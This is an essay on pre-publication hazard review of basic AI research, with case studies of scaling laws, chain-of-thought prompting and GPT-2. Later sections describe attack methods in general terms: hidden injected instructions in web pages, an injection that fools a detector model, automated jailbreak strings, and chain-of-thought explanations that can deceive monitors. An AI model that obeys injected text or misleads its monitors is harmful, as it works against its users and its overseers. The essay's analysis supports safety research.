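# Can reviewers predict the misuse of basic AI research before it is published?

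## What does a reviewer have to predict before an AI paper is released?

A pre-publication hazard review is an organisation's check of whether a piece of research could help someone cause harm. Biologists have a longer record of such reviews than computer scientists. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the dispute over bird flu experiments that began in 2011 as precedents for restricting publication when the danger to public health is severe. AI researchers took up the question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began to require authors to state the broader impact of their work. By 2021 some AI companies also had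 internal reviews but rarely published the details, according to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups.

### What the reviewer decides

A reviewer can release a paper as written, delay it, redact it or withhold it. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, the ethicist Hagendorff (2019) gives finer options, ranked from least to most revealing: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. The less a team shares, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, released only pseudocode to protect players and online poker companies. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study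 of how easily public posts can sway AI search engines, includes the measurements but omits the templates for producing such posts. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, sorts its projects in advance. Under its *Information Hazard Policy*, staff may share a secret project only with named individuals, a private one with a loosely bounded group, and a public one with anybody.

Researchers may recognize a hazard without acting on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a subject with obvious dangers. The authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work in 57% of the papers, but reported countermeasures in only 15%.

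Organisations also hold research back for reasons unrelated to hazard, and those delays are not evidence of whether anyone can foresee misuse. Google DeepMind embargoes certain papers for six months to keep a competitive edge, according to the Financial Times account relayed in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). OpenAI is holding back a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics while a committee of physicists decides whether it is correct, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

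### Basic research, misuse potential and information hazards

Basic AI research is work on general methods or properties of AI systems, rather than a finished tool or product. Examples include scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute) and chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A reviewer can test a finished model. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Reviewers can rarely test a basic result in this way. Partnership on AI says, for example, that a new technique for gradient descent, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors, is so far from any application that its possible consequences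 are too many to list, whereas software that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has a narrower set of uses.

Researchers rate general methods as less vulnerable to misuse than applications. In a 2022 survey reported in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), specialists in language technology scored their own tasks for vulnerability to misuse, from 1 to 5. Applications averaged 4.3 and general machine-learning methods 3.2. Only 48 people completed the survey, and the averages for some areas may rest on as few as three answers. The results also don't show whether methods are safer or their harms are just harder to picture. Conference paperwork also treats methods as less risky. The author checklist reproduced in *ReviewGuard* (2026) has an item on safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, and a team that releases only a method can truthfully mark it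 "not applicable".

Misuse potential is the harm that people could deliberately cause with a result and could not have caused as easily without its publication. Kaffee and colleagues define the related term "dual use" as malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. Their definition does not include a comparison with a world where the work stayed private. Hagendorff, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. This term is broader than the other two because it covers accidents as well as malice.

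### Six conditions

Six conditions must hold for the publication of a basic result to lead to misuse. The result must work beyond the paper's own setting, on larger models or different tasks. Other researchers must build on it. The improved method must add a harmful capability. Someone both able and willing must use that capability. Defences must fail to keep up. Finally, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the paper. A reviewer can reason about most of these conditions from technical knowledge and knowledge of likely attackers, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the paper had not been published.

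The figures below are invented. Each is the probability that a condition holds, given that all the conditions above it hold. The low and high columns show the range of estimates an honest reviewer might give.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works beyond the paper's setting | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Others build on it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Adds a harmful capability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
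| Someone able and willing uses it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Defences do not keep up | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Would not have happened anyway | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All six (product) | 0.04% | 0.8% | 8.5% |

No range in the table is wider than fourfold, but multiplying the six low estimates gives the paper about one chance in 2,800 of leading to misuse, and multiplying the six high estimates gives about one in 12, which is about 235 times higher. These extremes assume that the reviewer errs in the same direction on all six conditions. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale (the square root of the summed squares) leaves a spread of about tenfold. Full independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who underestimates the pace of the field will go too low on all of the first three conditions.

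The table also covers only one route to harm, and a general method has many. In the middle column, the probability that the result holds up and others build on it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If twenty different misuses then each have an independent 2% chance of meeting the remaining four conditions, the probability of at least one misuse is 0.42 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 14%, compared with 0.8% for the single route. So a reviewer of basic research can judge every misuse on their list correctly and still badly underestimate the total risk because the list is too short.

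### Attackers, defenders and the Goldilocks zone

The most careful treatment of the later conditions is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines whether publishing a result will help attackers more than defenders.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, their term for an actor getting the knowledge even if the paper is not published. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Whether a reviewer should also count likely publication by another research group is disputed, and Shevlane and Dafoe would leave it out. The next factor is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply the research. A reviewer has to predict whether attackers would read and understand the paper, and whether they would also have to find money, equipment and know-how to use it. The reviewer also has to predict whether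 they could misuse defensive knowledge, for instance by studying a detector's design in order to evade it.

Together, these two factors mean that publication most helps actors who are skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what a team releases. A deep insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and trained model weights help those who cannot pay for the training. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, almost every actor able to apply it falls inside the zone.

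For basic research, the zone is also likely to move. A paper without code is of little use to an amateur when it appears, but it often leads to further work that makes its methods easier to use. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise reviewers to assess the methods that will develop from a paper rather than the weaknesses of the current version. For example, after critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 objected that its text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, other teams soon built generators that followed directions such as a headline. The advice is sound, but it makes the reviewer's job harder because it requires forecasting a line of work that does not yet exist.

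Publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have known of the problem, if enough people then work on it, and if an effective defence exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Master-key locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks. When criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which can't be patched. An automatic detector might help, but running one could mean monitoring private calls.

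Researchers who favoured openness had argued, by analogy with computer security, that attackers would build text generators regardless and that defenders needed to study the models. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that this depends on the field, and they tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They base this on a comparison between fields and do not count actual misuse. They also consider only the security benefits of publishing, so a paper could fail their test and still deserve release.

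### Direct misuse and faster progress

Their framework deals only with deliberate misuse. Many people who worry about publishing basic AI research are concerned instead that a good result makes all AI systems improve sooner. Conjecture's policy explicitly targets information that brings artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) closer, and Conjecture expects its own safety research to produce such information.

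Reviewers often treat misuse and acceleration as one concern, but the two require different forecasts. A training method that makes every model slightly better could speed up the field a lot and still have almost no misuse potential, because it may give no particular attacker a specific advantage. To predict acceleration, a reviewer mainly needs to judge the first two conditions in the table, that the result generalises and that others build on it, and to estimate how much later the field would have got there on its own. The reviewer doesn't need to predict a malicious user, but does need a view on whether faster progress is harmful, which is contested. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, voiced support in September 2026 for a call to slow AI development, while many researchers regard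 faster progress as the point of their work. The two judgements belong in separate entries in the record, because a reviewer who holds a paper because "it makes models more capable" has made no prediction about misuse that anyone could later check.

### Foreseeable harms and the two errors

When harm follows from a paper, it matters whether the reviewer could have predicted it. Hagendorff distinguishes misuse that was "unforeseen but foreseeable" from misuse that was "completely unforeseen", but only in a table cell, without developing the distinction. A workable test is whether the information needed to predict the harm existed when the reviewer decided. If it did, a wider search or a better-chosen panel might have found it. If the harm depended on a later invention that nobody anticipated, more diligence would not have helped. What is foreseeable also depends on who reviews the paper, since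 a fraud investigator may recognize a danger that a machine-learning researcher does not see.

Researchers sometimes foresee harm and publish anyway. In 2018, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published software that guessed sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They warned in the paper that their findings threatened the safety of gay people, but argued that withholding the findings would deprive them of the chance to protect themselves. Hagendorff believes that papers almost certain to lead to abuse appear regularly. But his examples are mostly applications, and he thinks it is a mistake to restrict foundational research at all, because the same method has countless uses.

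A reviewer can make two errors: a missed hazard, which is letting through a paper that goes on to enable serious misuse, and a needless hold, which is delaying, redacting or withholding a harmless paper. A needless hold makes the work harder for other scientists to check and deprives its authors of credit that they may need for their careers. It can also leave defenders worse off. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, for example, justifies its release partly on the ground that platform developers and policymakers would otherwise have no evidence of how serious the problem is.

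An organisation can lift a hold later but cannot recall a published paper, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that the spread of dangerous information may be irreversible. This is a reason to lean towards caution when the possible harm is grave. However, reviewers are less likely to find out that they held back a harmless paper than that they released a dangerous one. Investigators may reveal a missed hazard by tracing an attack back to the published method, but a needless hold leaves almost no evidence of the mistake, because the evidence that the paper was harmless would have come from publishing it.

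## Did scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting look hazardous when first written up?

Scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting both contributed to today's language models, some of which can find flaws in software or solve open problems in mathematics. Neither result looked useful to an attacker when it first appeared. They are not a fair sample of basic research, because people remember them for what followed. But papers, essays and forum posts from the time show what evidence a reviewer would have had.

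### Scaling laws as a planning tool

The first broad measurements of scaling came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly a neural network's errors fall as its training data grows, in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained versions of a leading model on subsets of the data, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks.

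In all four fields the errors followed a power law, ε = α × m^β, where ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task and β is a negative exponent. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so a team can measure the error on a few small data sets and extend the line to larger ones that it has not yet collected. Better model designs lowered the line but did not make it steeper.

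Hestness and colleagues presented the result as a planning tool. They opened by mentioning better products, and their abstract suggested using the curves to debug models, set accuracy targets, decide when to collect more data and design computing systems. Misuse was not on that list. By their exponents, text also looked like the slowest field to improve. Halving the error of an image classifier would take about nine times as much data, while halving the loss of a word-prediction model would take about 39,000 times as much. A reviewer in 2017 therefore had more reason to worry that extra data would soon produce a dangerous system in speech or image recognition than in text.

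### The formula for model size

OpenAI took up the question about two years later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied language models alone, but measured the effects of model size and computing power as well as data. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network sets during training) and recorded each model's loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. For model size, they fitted this formula:

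L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula holds when data and training time are plentiful. The constant cancels out when two models are compared, so only the exponent matters. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%.

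Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and for compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. The table lists their exponents alongside the earlier ones from Baidu. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. The measures of error differ between tasks, and the final column assumes that each trend continues as far as the figure shown, which is doubtful for the largest figures.

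| Study | What grows | Exponent | Fall in error or loss from tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Data, image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| 2017 | Data, speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2017 | Data, translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| 2017 | Data, word prediction | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| 2020 | Parameters, language model | 0.076 | 16% | 9,100 times |
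| 2020 | Data, language model | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| 2020 | Compute, language model | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

### Why the formula mattered for investment

The formula mattered to companies because it let them predict how much a larger model would improve, even though a 16% cut in loss may seem small for a model ten times larger. A team that wanted to train a model a hundred times larger than any other could first train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results to the large one's expected loss. Before, the team had to pay for the large model and hope that it would be worth the money. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Its loss should be about 30% lower than GPT-2's according to the formula, provided that data doesn't run short.

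Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. They advised stopping training well before the model had finished improving. The details of the design mattered little. At a fixed size, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on the loss. A rival with a great deal of hardware could therefore benefit from the paper without a clever design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the advice about size with leading to large models such as GPT-3.

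The formula predicts only loss. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that someone still had to find out whether a lower loss made a model better at useful tasks, so an investor in 2020 had to take that partly on faith.

### What the authors wrote about risk

Kaplan and colleagues did not mention misuse anywhere from the introduction to the discussion of their scaling laws paper. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 less than a year earlier, so people at the company were used to asking how others might abuse a model. The researchers may still have worried about where scaling would lead. They thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who have both written about the dangers of advanced AI, for discussions and feedback. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, now heads Anthropic and insists that the industry must "pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining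 metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

A reviewer with only the manuscript would have found one hint of risk. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They did not name the capabilities, and they illustrated the point with the economy, whose steady overall growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated that its trends would have to break down at or before a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a million billion calculations a second.) The paper described this point as "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, whose training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of the estimated limit. Outside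 readers had good reason to think that the limit was remote, but an internal reviewer could have asked Tom Brown, a co-author of the scaling paper and first author of the GPT-3 paper, how large the next model would be.

### Who saw more in the curves

The essayist Gwern took the curves more seriously than most. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 appeared and revised since, Gwern argued that ordinary neural networks might reach general intelligence simply by being made larger. GPT-3's loss had continued along the predicted line, and the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability GPT-2 lacked. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, which was a lot for a machine-learning project but little by government or military standards, and that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million.

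Gwern was concerned mainly with the pace of AI, and complained in the essay that AI researchers had no coherent account of how progress happens or which achievements should cause alarm. That is a reason to worry about acceleration, but a reviewer could not use it to identify an attacker or a particular harm to prevent.

Before GPT-3, even Gwern wrongly suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend. After working out how cheap the next steps would be, Gwern still thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an "arms race". Yet for most of the next five years developers trained each major model on far more data than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and each new GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor. The article cites an estimate by Josh You, an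 analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A reviewer who shared Gwern's technical judgement in 2020 could still have approved the scaling paper because they expected few people to act on it.

According to Gwern, OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post, the paper drew little interest, and many other researchers thought it absurd to spend a hundred times more on the next model. Gwern was arguing against these researchers, so the account is partisan. Forum users also debated how much OpenAI had foreseen. One granted that OpenAI's staff had faith in scaling, but denied that any of them could have said in 2015 how large a model had to be before it did anything interesting.

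### What publication changed

OpenAI could have built GPT-3 without publishing its scaling paper, because its own researchers already had the result. Publication mattered for other groups, and they were close behind. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had already addressed how to predict the change in a model's error with its size, and described the power laws that Hestness and colleagues found as strikingly consistent. The OpenAI paper, by Kaplan and colleagues, cited recent work with a similar formula. It may have saved rivals months rather than years, though nobody can measure this.

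The paper also had little direct misuse potential, because few likely attackers fell inside Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Applying the scaling formula at a size that mattered required millions of dollars' worth of chips, which some companies and governments could afford in 2020 but an ordinary fraudster could not. Criminals could benefit only after a company had built a more capable model and given the public access to it. Given what people knew in 2020, a reviewer who considered only misuse would have been right to release the paper. A reviewer who expected it to speed up AI progress, and thought that harmful, would have had a much stronger case for delaying it.

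### From open result to trade secret

Three years later OpenAI was far more guarded. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training compute and the make-up of its data, giving both competition and safety as reasons. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors for 90 to 100 days.

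In late 2026 OpenAI released some of what it had been withholding. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Log-perplexity is the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, although OpenAI now measures it on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, 8% lower, and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce major results in mathematics, and Pachocki also links scores below 0.8 to new abilities in cybersecurity. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores.

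Pachocki weighed the release much as a reviewer would, but the harm he mentions is commercial. He writes that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. He wants AI developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can monitor their models better. He expects further powerful abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

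The main objections are to the measure itself. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind replied that a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's head of AI said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki has not proposed a figure or a date for the first limit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. On this reading, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which grew out of chain-of-thought prompting.

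### A technique that players found

Chain-of-thought prompting began with users of GPT-3, after the model was finished. In July 2020, some were playing AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and others had early access through OpenAI. Gwern recounts in *NN Inner Monologue* that these users noticed GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic such as multiplication, but did better when they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

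Gwern explains the effect by noting that a model that gets each of n steps right with probability p gets the whole problem right with probability pⁿ. For five steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of getting the whole problem right from 59% to 95%. Writing out the steps raises p by replacing one hard prediction with several easier ones. The players got this gain by changing what they typed, while Gwern estimates that a developer might have to scale a model up more than tenfold to match it without the technique.

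Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 did not write out its working unprompted because people rarely do so in the kind of text it learned to imitate. The model usually tried to give the answer at once, and got it wrong because it could keep intermediate results only in the text it had already produced.

One player's forum post from that month shows how unpromising the discovery could look. The player wanted GPT-3 to add up the items in a list, and led it through a conversation in which it split the job into two parts. The player then used one copy of the model to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. This method worked for short sums but struggled with large ones. The player was fairly confident that anyone patient could repeat the result in an hour, but a reader who tried got confused answers. Another reader warned that people would share examples in which a human was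 quietly doing much of the work. Others discussed programming tools and an idea for a start-up.

No laboratory reviewed this discovery before it became public, because outsiders using GPT-3 made it. OpenAI could have caught it only by predicting, before it gave them access, what thousands of them would type. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 reported the failures at multiplication, which suggested that the model lacked the ability. Tests on older models would not have helped either. According to Gwern, GPT-2 lacked the ability, which seemed to appear only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters.

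Gwern recognized the discovery as a remarkable new capability and publicized it. But Gwern's stated reasons for finding it interesting are scientific and unrelated to misuse: it greatly improves scores on standard tests, nobody predicted it, and it gives a model something like a working memory.

### From a prompt to reasoning models

Academic papers came later. Gwern's bibliography *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* includes a 2021 paper by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", in which a model writes down its intermediate calculations. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues published the paper that gave chain-of-thought prompting its name. They put a few examples, with the steps written out, before each question. Later that year Kojima and colleagues showed that the instruction "let's think step by step" could be enough without examples. Gwern calls these papers rediscoveries. The early history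 reached a general audience only in April 2026, when The Atlantic published Reisner's article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

GPT-3 users had already discussed the technique in Wei and colleagues' paper openly for eighteen months before it appeared, so holding the paper back would not have kept the technique secret. There were also very few people who could have used the method but not discovered it, since it required only typing a prompt, and many people who could do that could have stumbled on it. The papers did add systematic measurements, which are more convincing than a forum transcript, and a name, which made the technique easier to find. A reviewer could reasonably have expected the papers to speed up research, and would have been right. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on text that other models had written while reasoning step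 by step, with large gains in ability.

Written reasoning has also been used to attack language models. *Tree of Attacks*, a 2023 paper, describes a method in which one language model reasons its way to prompts that get past another model's safeguards. To predict this in 2022, a reviewer would have had to foresee two things that don't follow from a paper about solving arithmetic problems: that people would use language models to attack other language models, and that the attacking model would do better if it reasoned in writing.

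Companies then began to train models to reason in this way without a special prompt. Pachocki writes that OpenAI created its reasoning models because GPT-4 had turned out to be good at using a chain of thought. Such models were still new in 2024, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics at the first attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained a reasoning model.

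A reviewer in 2020 who correctly extended Kaplan and colleagues' curves could still have missed much of the progress that followed, because some of it came from chain-of-thought reasoning. Pachocki notes that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance.

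### Reasoning as a means of monitoring

Written reasoning later became useful for safety because a person or another program can check the steps a model writes out for signs of a forbidden action. Pachocki treats these chain-of-thought monitors as part of current practice. He suggests that developers should reach a milestone, such as a successor to these monitors, before they go past the first limit on perplexity.

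A model's written chain of thought is not always a reliable record of its reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes explanations that misstate the reasons for a model's answer. In 2025 Arnav and colleagues studied how such explanations can fool a monitor. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking models for bad behaviour to become less effective as perplexity falls further.

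A reviewer in January 2022 could hardly have counted monitoring as a benefit of publishing Wei and colleagues' paper, because developers did not yet routinely train models to reason in writing. Withholding the paper would not have kept the technique from AI companies, which could have read about it on public forums. Withholding it might have delayed the outside researchers who later tested whether a model's written reasoning matches what the model actually does.

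## How well did the risk statements published with attack techniques and GPT-2 hold up?

The misuse of an attack technique ought to be easier to predict than the misuse of a scaling law, because an attack is meant to make a system do something its owner does not want. Yet some researchers who described the best-known attacks on AI systems wrote nothing about misuse, while others made forecasts that readers can now check. The most detailed forecast came with a trained model, GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI listed the misuses it feared, and it then spent nine months looking for them.

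### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, a group working mainly at Google and New York University, found in 2013 that image-recognition networks would misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In one set of illustrations, a leading network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still got 51% right when random noise made them hardly readable to people, but much fainter adversarial changes reduced the score to zero.

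The group presented this as one of two "counter-intuitive properties" of neural networks. Neither their introduction nor their discussion mentions misuse. The application they tried was benign. They cut a digit-reading network's error rate from about 1.6% to below 1.2% by adding adversarial examples to its training data.

A reviewer with a background in security might instead have worried about the finding that pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on different data. An attacker might therefore not need access to the system they wanted to fool. Among six digit-reading networks, the success rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

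In 2013 the attack had no worthwhile target. The networks in the paper sorted digits and photographs, and hardly anybody stood to gain from making one mislabel a picture as an ostrich. But the weakness lasted. Ten years later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described adversarial attacks as still omnipresent in computer vision. Developers almost never used the best defences, which ran slowly, made the system worse at its ordinary work and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. This is a judgement about the technology, and it doesn't measure how often anyone used the attacks to commit crimes. Still, a reviewer who approved the 2013 paper because they expected a quick fix would have been wrong.

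### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, according to *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024). Many people first heard of prompt injection in September 2022 because of a Twitter bot. Remoteli.io, a remote job site, had set up the bot to answer mentions of remote work with text from GPT-3. Users found they could dictate its replies, and made it claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threaten the American president.

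Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) described the bot's output as embarrassing and ridiculous, while Gizmodo called the exploit potentially devastating and reported that it left some AI researchers and developers as concerned as they were amused. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected examples on his blog, recorded an early sign that the flaw would be hard to fix. A language model used to detect injections answered that there were none, because the injected text included an instruction to give that answer.

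Nobody wrote a risk statement for the Twitter attack, because users discovered it on a live product, just as players of a text-adventure game had discovered chain-of-thought prompting two years earlier. An observer in 2022 could have rated the immediate harm as low, since the bot could only post tweets. Developers then began to connect models to browsers and email. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* explains that this allowed attackers to leave instructions in a page or message for somebody else's assistant to read, instead of addressing the model directly. In the paper's harmless example, a page contains an instruction to reply only in emojis, written in white text on a white background. A serious attack would harm a user who never saw the text.

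Injection is more dangerous with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for two reasons. An attacker can use whatever powers the user has given the agent, such as sending mail or running code. An agent may also read far more text from strangers than a bot that answers tweets. If each injection works only 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an agent that reads 200 of them has an 87% chance of following at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The prank of September 2022 could therefore become a serious attack without anyone improving the technique.

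### Two forecasts about jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its maker trained it to refuse. Before 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. Zou and colleagues automated this, producing strings of text that a user could add to many different requests. Strings developed on freely available models also worked on commercial ones. The researchers tried several strings in turn and got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87% of a set of harmful requests and GPT-4 with about half, but they rarely succeeded with Claude 2.

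"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) presented an automated way to jailbreak language models. The researchers published the method and code after warning OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In a short ethics section, they reasoned that handmade jailbreaks were already widespread, so the extra harm from releasing an automated method was "small for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as more people adopted language models and as developers built systems that act on their own. They also argued that the techniques were simple, resembled earlier ones and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team".

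"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" forecast little immediate harm, which is believable given the answers it reports. When the researchers asked Google's Bard for a plan to destroy humanity, its list included a large asteroid impact. The forecast of growing risk depended on what future models could do, and models can now do much more. A jailbreak of a bug-finding model such as Claude Mythos Preview would be far more useful to a criminal than a jailbreak of Bard. The original attack strings may be useless by now, since the researchers expected them to stop working after they warned the companies. But their forecast was about automated attacks in general, and they doubted that anyone knew how to remove the underlying weakness.

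Their claim that any dedicated team could have found the attack is less well supported. They asked why nobody had found such a simple attack before, and noted that earlier attempts at automatic search had failed. They tentatively suggested that researchers had concentrated on fooling programs that classify text, and that extracting harmful answers became a reasonable goal only once models were powerful enough to give them. Other teams might well have succeeded soon afterwards, but the attack was not obvious in July 2023. In any case, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", because otherwise every team can excuse its decision by saying that another team would do the same.

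Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, Zou and colleagues could draw on ten years of experience with adversarial examples. They asked what would happen if attacks on language models followed the same pattern as attacks on vision systems. Knowing how the vision attacks had developed helped them predict what would happen with language models.

### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI could test GPT-2 before deciding what to release. Its researchers soon found that the model could easily produce malicious-looking text, according to MIT Technology Review. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, the company listed four possible misuses:

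- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other private information)

OpenAI added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate. It published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2, but held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It did not try to withhold the underlying ideas. The company wrote that these ideas were central to AI research, and that nobody could control such work without slowing the whole field.

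OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November (Synced, 2019). From May it also shared the two largest versions with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the intervals allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In effect, OpenAI reviewed its decision several times. In August it said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind.

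A staged release works only while the developer keeps control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI tried a similar approach with the image generator Stable Diffusion, letting people use it online before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The critics' case

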